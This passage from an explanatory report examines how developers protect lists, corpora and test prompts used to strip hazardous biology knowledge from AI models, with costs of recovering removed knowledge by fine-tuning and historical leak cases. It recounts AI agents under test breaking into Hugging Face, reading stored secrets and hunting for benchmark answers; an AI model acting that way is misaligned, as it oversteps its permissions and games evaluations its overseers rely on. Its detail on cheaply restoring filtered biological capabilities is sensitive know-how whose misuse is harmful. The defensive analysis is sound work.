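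Anyone who has labelled data can rebuild a classifier with little computation. Training the one in *Deep Ignorance* took about 0.02% of the computing power needed to train one of the project's language models. Keeping the weights secret is therefore of little use if the labelled data are public. If the labels are secret, the weights deserve similar protection, because a thief could use them to get much of the benefit of the labels without the documents.

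EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* describes the released collection as 18 language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one of them trained on unfiltered data. The models are much less sensitive than a classifier. They are also weaker than other open models of the same size, which the researchers cite as one reason they considered the release safe.

### Test questions and results

WMDP's questions come with answers, so anyone can read the facts they test. This is tolerable because those facts are proxies for hazardous knowledge. BioTIER's prompts ask for more dangerous information but come without answers, so at first sight they seem fairly harmless.

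Novices often don't know what to ask. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one over three rounds. The Catastrophe Avoidance set has 249 prompts, the set for verified scientists has 149, and the harmless set has 144. Each prompt is labeled with details including its theme and the estimated skill of the person asking. Someone who stole the prompts would have a tested set of expert questions, sorted by subject and skill level, and could put them to any model that would answer.

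Such models are easy to find. Marshall and colleagues ran each of the 398 restricted prompts ten times on 52 models. The most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, refused only 5.6% of the time. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the time but also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts.

For these figures, the graders recorded only whether the permissive model's response contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for, not whether it was correct. They counted partial answers and answers with warnings. Marshall and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how much information a user could get. They plan to measure the quality of the answers later, and until they do, nobody can say how much the full set of prompts would help a novice.

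The paper prints nine sample prompts, six of them from the restricted sets. It also gives the number of prompts about each agent on the public control lists. Organisations with a record in AI safety research can request the rest of the data. Developers who get the prompts might train their models to refuse those exact questions, so the researchers keep a separate set to detect this.

The researchers were most careful with one result. A single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. They call this theme "CA-1" and say that its name is "anonymized for safety". The paper prints the names of all the themes, so the sensitive information is which of them is connected with these failures. That link would show a reader where even the most cautious models give answers. Developers need to know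 it to fix the problem, but the researchers can tell them privately.

A test report can thus be more hazardous than the questions behind it, but it also goes out of date faster. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models a few weeks later, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. A weakness may become safe to publish once developers have fixed it, whereas a good expert question can stay useful for years.

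### What the projects released

Developers with genuinely hazardous materials could not safely copy all of these decisions. *Deep Ignorance* could publish its instructions for making a blocklist because the papers those instructions require concern proxy knowledge. If the seed corpus were more dangerous, the instructions would still be fairly harmless, but sharing the corpus with anyone who registered would not be. BioTIER is a better guide for these developers, although it contains questions rather than documents.

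| Project | Material | Released | Withheld or restricted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Test questions | All questions and answers | Which paper each question came from | *Deep Ignorance* reports none |
| WMDP | Biology forget set | To registered users | From everyone else | *Deep Ignorance* reports none |
| WMDP | Blocklist | Nothing | The whole list | *Deep Ignorance* reports none |
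| *Deep Ignorance* | Blocklist | 100 of 6,178 terms, and the prompts used to make the list | The paper does not print the other terms | None |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Classifier | Training method and settings | Not among the listed models | None |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Removed documents | A description of the kinds of text removed | The documents | "Abundance of caution" |
| BioTIER | Topic outline | All 53 themes, with descriptions | The table omits the finer categories | None |
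| BioTIER | Prompts | Nine samples | The rest, except on request | None for the restriction; a separate set is kept to detect training on the test |
| BioTIER | Results | Refusal rates for 52 models | The name of the theme that models most often failed to refuse | "For safety" |

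## Using removal data to teach a model the removed knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* used WMDP's biology papers to build its filter, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the same papers to see whether this would restore the removed knowledge. The papers suited both uses because a seed corpus or forget set contains the text experts consider most representative of the unwanted knowledge, and such text is also good teaching material.

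A thief can train a model on a stolen corpus without reading it. Training on all of WMDP's papers takes only hours. The thief needs enough skill to run the training, but no knowledge of biology.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The experiment compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. The researchers then added *circuit breaking* to some of the models trained on unfiltered text. This safeguard scrambles a trained model's internal response to hazardous text.

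The models were tested on WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the public version. In one of the study's stricter versions, the model judges each possible answer without seeing the others, and guessing would get 25% right. The unfiltered model got 36% and the filtered models between 24% and 27%. The filter had removed almost all the knowledge this test could detect, although the unfiltered model had not known much to begin with.

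The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to a model's parameters. This amounted to 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training text. *Deep Ignorance* describes the filtered models as resistant to up to about this much fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Earlier studies had undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

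Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. An attacker therefore doesn't need a stolen corpus to recover knowledge from a circuit-broken model, because the model still contains it and almost any further training brings it out. A stolen corpus is more useful the more thoroughly the developer has removed the knowledge, and most useful against a model that never learned it.

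*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a later study partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, treats the 10,000 steps as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost performance, rather than as a period of resistance. The two descriptions are compatible if the models learned slowly and caught up only near the end. The paper estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered much sooner, after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, but it was smaller, and they measured how well it predicted text rather than how many questions it could answer.

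These figures all apply to an attacker who already has suitable text. The experiment in effect simulated a leak of the forget set. After such a leak, overcoming the filter would still cost an attacker about $50.

### Good data as the attacker's bottleneck

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 training steps is not very much. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the chips, code and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost. The paper therefore predicts that the attacker's bottleneck will become good training text rather than computing power.

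The $200,000 cited as the cost of making WMDP is only a rough guide to the cost of assembling a corpus, because it also paid for test questions and for material on other subjects, which an attacker would not need. But even a much lower figure is far more than the cost of computing. If assembling a corpus costs $20,000 and fine-tuning costs $50, stealing the corpus cuts the attacker's costs by more than 99%.

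This argument assumes that a quick, careless collection would work much less well than an expert one. The researchers admit that this is not well understood. Their experiment does not settle the question, because WMDP's experts had written the test questions from some of the same papers, which gave those papers an advantage over any other collection on that test.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the false versions into the last phase of training, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to teach the right ones. This worked no better than filtering alone. To their surprise, fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text on roughly the right subject helped the models exploit clues in the questions without learning any correct facts. If so, part of any gain from training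 on the genuine papers may also come from better test-taking, and the experiment would somewhat overstate how much knowledge an attacker recovers.

The gap between the cost of data and the cost of training can be even wider for biological AI tools. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. They think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful capabilities too, but they are unsure and expect the answer to vary between biological problems. They also point out that AI agents could make new datasets by collecting information scattered through the appendices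 of published articles. Stealing a corpus saves that kind of labour, so a corpus may become less valuable to steal as agents get better at the work.

### Models of proteins and genomes

In biology, some data come with labels that make them easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a public database, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The gap grew with model size. In the largest model, filtering also lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

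Fine-tuning on the removed viral families restored the knowledge that the filter had removed. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79. The same recovery cost about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters, and pennies for the smallest models. The researchers suggest that the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would keep the cost below $8,000, which would not deter a determined group much.

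They did not count the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which is reasonable because most of them are public. Anyone who knows that a developer excluded viral proteins can look them up, and developers of biological models often publish such exclusion rules. The list itself would give an attacker little expert knowledge about what to select. Hiding the list of viral families would delay only an attacker who could not guess that a safety filter had removed viruses.

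The protein study also found that removing only some viral families from a model's training data mostly weakened the model on those families, and that the models did not readily compensate by learning from other viruses. Restricting access to data could therefore be effective if the data are not already public, as with new laboratory measurements. The researchers withheld their models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code because they considered their main finding a possible information hazard.

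An attacker may not need the exact data that the developer removed. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested this on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species, and then measured how well it predicted the missing one. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one chip, it predicted that species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data.

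Leaving out a whole genus made the results much weaker. In one family of viruses, 1,000 training steps brought only partial improvement on the missing genus, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Hiding the name of a single species is nearly useless if data on its relatives is available. Excluding a broader group forces the attacker to find data closer to the real target, but a broader group is also easier to guess.

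In a longer fine-tuning run of about 29 chip-hours, Wei and colleagues raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations from 0.034 to 0.164. They reached almost the same correlation, 0.159, without any fine-tuning, by reading signals inside the model that its ordinary output does not reveal. Some of the missing ability was apparently already in the model, so recovering it would have required neither the list nor the data. These correlations are low, however. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language summary of the work by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls a value of around 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse. Evo 2 was also the only filtered model they tested.

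Righetti and colleagues report a direct test of whether withholding a dataset prevents others from repeating the fine-tuning done with it. An earlier team had partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning it on sequences from harmful human viruses, which the team deliberately did not publish. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to build a similar dataset from public sources and repeat the fine-tuning. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. Black, who had worked on the earlier study, confirmed that the new dataset was as described.

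In the repeat, the model got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Lukosiute also had fine-tuning code that the earlier team lacked. Still, withholding the dataset delayed her by a weekend at most. She and her co-authors published the result because they think the present risk is low, since other public models already outperform the fine-tuned Evo 2.

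### Using a stolen corpus without training

Someone with a stolen corpus could also put its documents into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by having a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts.

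These questions required little more than finding an answer in a short passage. The researchers note that a model may not help much in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly. That seems right for a clearly written abstract, but it is less convincing for a technical paper that the person cannot follow, which a capable model could explain or connect with another paper. The experiment did not test this, and its models were weak even for their size.

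The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer that runs its own model can screen prompts for hazardous documents. The researchers suggest that such a developer could also make use of the weakness by training a model without the hazardous knowledge and letting it consult a database of that knowledge only when working for trusted users. The database would need strong protection, since it would be a well-organised collection of the material the developer had removed.

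### When hiding the data helps

Public data can still be hard to assemble. WMDP's papers are as public as the viral sequences, but no database labels the papers that biosecurity experts would choose, so an attacker has to reproduce the experts' choices or steal them. Keeping the corpus secret probably provides much of the protection here, and after a leak the cost of computing would be almost the only obstacle left. Anyone can find viral sequences by name, so hiding the list of them protects very little, and a developer has to rely on other safeguards, such as controlling access to the model.

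Many real removals will fall somewhere between these cases, and a developer could test where its own corpus lies. It could give a separate team only the topic headings and a current AI agent, and ask them to assemble a rival corpus. It could then fine-tune one copy of the filtered model on each corpus and compare how much of the removed knowledge each copy recovers, using questions that the experts did not write from the material they selected. If the rival corpus worked about as well, sharing the original with outside reviewers would add little risk. A large gap would indicate how much a leak of the original could help someone restore the knowledge. The developer would have to repeat the test from time to time, because a better agent might close the gap, and guard the rival corpus as carefully as the original.

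## Removing knowledge without writing a complete list

A developer might do better never to assemble a corpus that would save an attacker so much work if stolen. It could instead remove less dangerous knowledge closely related to the real target, exclude a whole field under a public rule, or have a language model judge each document against a general description. It could also divide the list among experts and destroy the working files afterwards. Only the public rule requires no sensitive file, and each approach misses some hazards, removes some harmless knowledge, or both.

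### Proxy knowledge

Experts wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) by starting from threat models, which describe how someone might use an AI model to prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The questions cover three kinds of knowledge related to the hazardous knowledge itself. A precursor comes before the hazardous knowledge, as published research on altering known pathogens comes before designing new ones. A neighbour is closely related knowledge in the same subject that is less sensitive. A component is one part of a larger capability, such as a single element of a cyberweapon. The first release had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The current version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

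At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team immediately dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers helped check the benchmark against American export controls. Anjali Gopal, a co-author, told TIME that careless disclosure in biosecurity can amount to telling people "exactly where you go to find the biggest type of threat".

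In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety (*Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*) explains that gathering the truly hazardous information would be risky in itself, because someone could leak or steal it. The team's unlearning method therefore removes whole topics. The current version, RMU, adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

*average of ‖new(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖new(t) − old(t)‖² over ordinary text*

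In this formula, old(t) and new(t) are the model's internal activity for a token t before and after the change, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activity in that direction, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The first term pushes the model's activity on hazardous text towards a meaningless point, while the second keeps its activity on other text close to what it was before. The method doesn't require anyone to specify which facts the model should lose.

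The experts had rejected 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used these to test whether removing a proxy also removes more dangerous knowledge. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, on the public and withheld questions before and after unlearning. Its accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. They report that its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to this both before and after unlearning, and conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The Center for AI Safety, in an announcement also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, went further, claiming that unlearning the proxy "successfully removes" the model's knowledge on the withheld questions.

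The evidence better supports the more cautious conclusion. With only 122 questions, a score of about 31% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The test used one model, and the withheld questions came from the same project as the public ones, so they probably cover closely related facts. Li and colleagues also accept that a public benchmark cannot list every sensitive area of biology, and the result may not extend to the areas they left out.

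The project was meant to avoid creating a list of hazardous knowledge, but it still produced a short one, the 122 questions that experts singled out as too sensitive to publish. Someone has to guard these questions or delete them, and deleting them would make it impossible to repeat the test on newer models.

Most of the harmless knowledge lost in unlearning was in subjects closely related to the target. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Zephyr-7B and a larger model, Yi-34B. The last four rows come from a public test of general knowledge.

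| Subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| All general subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |

The models kept most of their biology but lost virtually all the virology that this test can detect. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia, so little in the training helped the models keep introductory virology. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers to use as ordinary text, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the forget set. They did not try to unlearn chemistry. According to TIME, they judged that dangerous chemistry was too closely connected to the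 rest of the subject and could do less damage.

Unlearning can even reduce a model's accuracy on unrelated subjects. *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) describes a test in which researchers replaced one wrong answer in each general-knowledge question with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget set. The original model generally did better after this change, presumably because the new answer was easy to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28%.

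*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* attributes part of the difficulty to benchmarks that do not specify in enough detail what to forget and what to keep. More detailed benchmarks would probably preserve harmless knowledge, but experts would have to list the hazardous knowledge item by item to create them. Proxies were meant to make that list unnecessary.

### How much knowledge proxy unlearning removes

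Low scores after unlearning can also overstate how much knowledge the model has lost. Li and colleagues looked for the missing answers in the model's internal activity and did only slightly better than guessing. But when they fine-tuned a related model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They concede that RMU, which changes only three of the model's layers, may hide knowledge more than remove it.

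Later researchers disagree about how well RMU withstands prompting alone. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and one other method and found that simple changes to the prompt could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, which is far worse than guessing on a four-choice test, so part of the gain may come from a damaged model starting to answer normally again. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compared eight methods on WMDP. RMU held up well, while a model treated with another method, ELM, reached up to 57.3% accuracy on material it had supposedly unlearned.

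Unlearning does worse on the harder test of retraining. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, RMU and the other techniques tested never came close to halving a model's accuracy on held-out questions after retraining. Proxy unlearning therefore seems better suited to models that a developer hosts itself, where it can control fine-tuning, than to models anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering on proxies removes knowledge more thoroughly, but filtering has the same gaps in coverage. Much unlearning research also still relies on small, old models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) again uses WMDP with Zephyr-7B, which dates from 2023.

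### A broad public rule

Some developers of biological models have excluded training data using rules so broad that publishing them gives an attacker almost no help. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leave out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leave out a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues, who describe both rules, say the ESM3-open exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

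Maiwald and colleagues also tested the effects of broader filtering on their own protein models. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the entries in the database. Their broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of entries, about 98% of which the narrowest filter would have kept. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter damaged predictions of viral proteins about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did, and predictions of other proteins hardly changed.

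A broad rule mainly burdens people who study viruses for good reasons. A ban on all viral proteins removes even proteins from viruses that infect only bacteria, and Evo 2's rule leaves those viruses in. Both rules remove data that could help researchers develop vaccines or gene therapies. One remedy, which Li and colleagues suggest for unlearning, is to give approved users an unrestricted model. The developer then has to check who those users are and what they intend to do.

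A broad rule also misses hazards. Evo 2's rule covers only viruses, so it does not exclude dangerous bacteria or their toxins. Filters for viruses also work unevenly across virus families. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, one family accounted for roughly three quarters of the lost ability in one test, while some families showed almost no loss in another. Permitted data can also restore part of what a rule removes. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its correlation with the measured effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model without using viral sequences, which make full recovery easy.

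Such rules are easier to apply to sequences than to ordinary text, because public databases label each sequence with its organism, though Maiwald and colleagues still had to correct some classifications by hand and search for close relatives of the excluded proteins. Web pages have no such labels, so a developer that wanted to leave out virology would need a classifier to recognise it, which could be trained on ordinary textbooks without any list of dangerous papers. The loss of harmless knowledge would be much larger than for a protein model, because a chatbot with no knowledge of virology would be of little use to medical students or to people asking about a vaccine.

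### A written rubric applied by a model

A rubric is meant to avoid this loss by describing what makes a document dangerous, whatever its subject. Li and colleagues used one to build their cybersecurity forget set. They used keyword search to collect passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then had Mixtral, an open-weight model, score each passage from 0 to 10. Passages were supposed to score high if they had enough technical detail and clear instructions to let a reader carry out an attack, and low if they merely discussed the subject. The team kept only passages that scored at least 9.

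The rubric names no hazardous fact, but it has a space for the topics of concern, so the team still needed a short topic outline. The team also needed the keywords, and a dangerous passage containing none of them never reached Mixtral. A developer could skip the keyword stage and have a model read everything, but this is expensive. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one pass over the 550 billion tokens used for each *Deep Ignorance* model would cost $550,000, and a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would cost $20 million. Chen and colleagues gave most of this work to a small model to reduce the cost.

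Even a model that read every document would miss some hazards. If it judges documents one at a time, it cannot notice that two harmless-looking papers are dangerous together. A model given only a general description of what to remove must also work out whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous, which requires knowledge of the subject. A developer may therefore need to keep an unfiltered model to build a filtered one.

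The threshold mostly determines how much harmless knowledge a rubric removes. A threshold of 9 suits a forget set, which can leave out doubtful examples. In data filtering, it would let through every hazardous document that the model scored at 8. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch more hazardous documents, but also more textbooks, news reports and advice for people defending their systems.

The rubric can be fairly harmless, but the passages that score 9 or 10 are much more dangerous because the model judged them to contain usable instructions. In data filtering, a developer can avoid storing these passages by discarding each flagged document as soon as the model has scored it, since only the remaining text goes into training. Anyone who obtained both the original and the filtered text could still compare them and recover what was removed. In unlearning, the developer cannot discard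 the flagged documents this way, because they are the forget set.

### Dividing the list and deleting it afterwards

A list written by experts does the least damage to harmless knowledge. Dividing the list among several people keeps that advantage while ensuring that no single person holds all of it. This approach seems to be untested for AI models. In WMDP and BioTIER, several experts instead reviewed each question to catch mistakes.

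Splitting a list among several people reduces the danger if an attacker mainly wants the complete list or the connections between its entries, but increases it if a single entry would be enough. Suppose that one person holds the 1,200-document expert list from the invented collection and has a 1% chance of leaking it. If ten people instead hold 120 entries each, with the same chance of a leak, the expected number of leaked entries is still 12. The chance that something leaks rises from 1% to nearly 10%, but the whole list is very unlikely to leak.

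Review reduces the protection. If two colleagues check each part, every expert sees about 30% of the list, and as few as four people could together hold all of it. Without review, mistakes go uncorrected and some experts will be stricter than others. In either case, experts who see only part of the list may miss items that are dangerous in combination. One aim of dividing the list is to keep anyone from writing down such a combination, so these omissions are partly a result of the protection.

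Nobody has to join the parts to use them. A filter can run through the training data once for each part. RMU already uses separate forget sets, alternating between biology and cybersecurity updates. But the engineers who run the training system could probably collect every part, so dividing the list protects it better from the experts than from the developer's own staff.

Deleting the files after training shortens the time in which someone can steal them, but it protects a file only if the file is hard to make again. The documents removed in *Deep Ignorance* are easy to regenerate with the filter and the source text, so the developer would lose little by deleting them, but doing so would hardly delay a thief who had taken the filter. Expert labels and questions are much harder to replace. Deleting them would give more protection, but the developer would have to pay experts again for its next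 model. The new experts might also disagree with the first ones about what to remove, which would make the two models hard to compare.

Deletion also makes an audit harder. Without the removed documents and the labels, an auditor has little basis for estimating how much harmless science the filter took out or how many hazardous documents it missed. The auditor could still test the finished model, but a low score might mean only that the model was weak to begin with.

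Correcting a filter's mistake can cost far more than finding it. If a check finds hazardous documents that the filter missed, the surest remedy is to filter again and retrain the model from scratch, which can cost millions of dollars, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*. Researchers there have developed a cheaper method that erases unwanted information using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A developer could use this method only if it had not deleted its checkpoints along with its other working files, and it would have to guard them, because a checkpoint from before an unlearning step still contains the knowledge the step was meant to remove.

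A developer can therefore delete the flagged documents and their scores soon after filtering if it keeps the filter and an exact copy of the source text, so that an auditor can regenerate them. It should probably keep the expert labels and withheld questions, under strict protection, for as long as it expects to audit the model or repeat the removal.

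## How a list can leak

Developers keep expert labels and withheld questions for later audits, and these are worth stealing for as long as they exist. Staff can also publish a file by mistake, a court can order a company to hand it over, and outsiders can sometimes work out what a developer removed without seeing the list.

### Theft

Software companies keep records of the security flaws in their own products, including flaws they have not yet fixed. In 2013 a skilled hacking group broke into Microsoft's database of these flaws. Microsoft did not tell the public or its customers the extent of the attack, which Reuters reported in 2017 from the accounts of five former employees. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft’s quiet response to database hack in 2013*, which carried the Reuters report, the database described critical, unfixed flaws in some of the world's most widely used software,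 including Windows. An attacker who finds a possible flaw alone has to test whether it is real, but Microsoft had already confirmed the flaws in its database.

The former employees said that the database had been poorly protected, BetaNews reports. Microsoft later moved the server off its corporate network, according to INCIBE's *Microsoft hides an attack on one of its databases*. If it had done so earlier, the intruders would have needed a separate way into the server. Microsoft also investigated whether anyone had used the stolen information in attacks, but reached no firm conclusion. A developer whose target list was stolen would probably know even less about how it was used, because finding a paper through the list and reading it leaves less evidence than breaking into a computer.

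Microsoft could make the stolen list worthless by fixing the flaws, and according to DV Hardware it probably did so within months. Nobody can fix a published method of causing harm this way, so a stolen list of hazardous publications would stay useful for as long as the methods in them work. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come before the theft.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Some datasets there, including WMDP's biology forget set, are open only to people who register or apply. According to The Record, Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. OpenAI later said in a technical report that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, according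 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

It is unclear from public accounts whether the agents opened any restricted collection of hazardous material. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test used in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Dubach (2026), in a personal blog post titled *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, mentions five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmarks. If that is right, the agents were probably looking for test material rather than biology papers, though test material can also be hazardous.

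Registration controls who can download a file through the website, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is already on the platform's servers. The owner of a restricted dataset could have protected it by encrypting the files before uploading them and keeping the key elsewhere. OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes a first warning in late May and a second on 27 June, after which staff decided the evaluation could continue.

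The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. A developer that stores its target list on a network where its models work should therefore assume that those models might steal it. If a model trained without the hazardous knowledge could open the folder of removed documents, the removal would have achieved very little.

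### Publication by mistake and on purpose

In May 2009 the White House sent Congress a draft declaration of American civilian nuclear sites, intended for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It was more than 260 pages long and covered hundreds of facilities. Its cover letter described it as "sensitive but unclassified", according to the Federation of American Scientists. A clerk of the House of Representatives forwarded it to the Government Printing Office without restrictions or handling instructions, and the office printed it and put it online. The office's Inspector General investigated and found no wrongdoing, because whoever orders a publication is responsible for identifying sensitive material.

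The federation found the document and republished it at the start of June. The original was offline by 2 June, but WikiLeaks soon had a copy too, according to Computerworld. Taking down a list does little once strangers have downloaded it.

Opinions differed on how much harm the release did. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Senator Christopher Bond, who called the document "a virtual treasure map". According to PBS News Hour's *List of U.S. Nuclear Sites Mistakenly Released on Web* (2009), the Obama administration replied that most of the information was already public. That December the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the release had not damaged national security and that the sites needed no extra protection. It still recommended stricter procedures, which surprised the Federation of American Scientists.

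The auditors' finding is better evidence than the predictions made after the 2010 cable leak, because the auditors examined what had happened. However, they had only six months of events to examine, and an expert seed corpus would add far more to public knowledge than this list did.

Proper handling instructions might have prevented the release, but they work only if everyone who passes on the file includes them and every recipient reads them. Encryption is more reliable because a printer without the key can't publish the document by accident. AI researchers routinely publish their code and data, so a seed corpus left in a project folder could easily be released with everything else. Keeping the removal materials in a separate system that cannot publish files would prevent this.

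The leak of Australia's web blocklist in March 2009 was deliberate. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) kept a secret list of web pages with illegal or prohibited content. WikiLeaks published a list of about 2,400 addresses that it said came from the authority. Stephen Conroy, the communications minister, said that this was not the official list, though the two shared some addresses. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group, also doubted that the published list was an exact copy, because it had more entries than ACMA had reported. WikiLeaks then posted a newer list with entries up to 18 March, according to iTnews' *ACMA blacklist proves too popular for Wikileaks*.

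The list contained obvious mistakes. *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009, Associated Press) reported that a manager at a dentist's office said ACMA had confirmed her site was on the list. Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked* also found two bus companies and several Wikipedia entries. Owners of blocked sites had no right of appeal, so secrecy had helped keep the errors from being corrected. Independent reviewers might have removed many of these errors, which would have reduced the motive for leaking the list.

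ACMA's list was difficult to keep secret because so many people already had it. Cluley wrote in *Has Australian list of banned websites been leaked?* that the list had gone to internet providers that were testing filters. Computerworld reported that a web filter operator was the source of the leak. Crikey wrote that free trial versions of some filtering software contained the list, so members of the public had copies on their computers without knowing it.

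An AI developer that filters training data can keep its list private, because the filter runs only on its own machines and customers receive just the finished model. A list is more exposed when it is part of screening software that runs on a customer's computer, or of a filter that the developer gives to partners. Scrambling the entries before distributing them does not always protect them, and outsiders have cracked a German blocklist that was distributed this way.

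### Comparing a dataset before and after cleaning

Someone is most likely to compare the original and filtered versions of a dataset when both are public. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training image models, faced this problem in 2024. Its LAION-5B dataset contained links to 5.8 billion images on the web, with their captions. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher, David Thiel, reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and asked everyone to delete or clean their copies, but it could not force them to.

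LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 suspect links, including Thiel's 1,008, to make the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It thinks most of the others were already dead. If it had removed nothing else, anyone could have obtained an exact list of the suspect links by comparing the new dataset with the old one. But it also removed about 65 million links that automatic filters had flagged as probably explicit, and about 176 million in a second, stricter version. LAION therefore considers a comparison safe, because any illegal links are "safely buried in the large pool of other irrelevant samples". It recommends that organisations that still have the old dataset compare the versions to clean their copies.

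Lift, the measure of how much a list concentrates hazardous items, makes it possible to check this claim.

| Links removed | Suspect links among them | Lift of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 2,236 suspect links | All | about 2.6 million |
| About 65 million | 1 in 29,000 | about 89 |
| About 176 million | 1 in 79,000 | about 33 |

The extra removals greatly reduced the lift, though not to 1. They were not "irrelevant", since the filters had picked them out for being explicit. But someone with the old dataset could already have produced a similar set by running such a filter, so comparing the old and new datasets probably gives an attacker little new information. LAION's method seems sound for this case.

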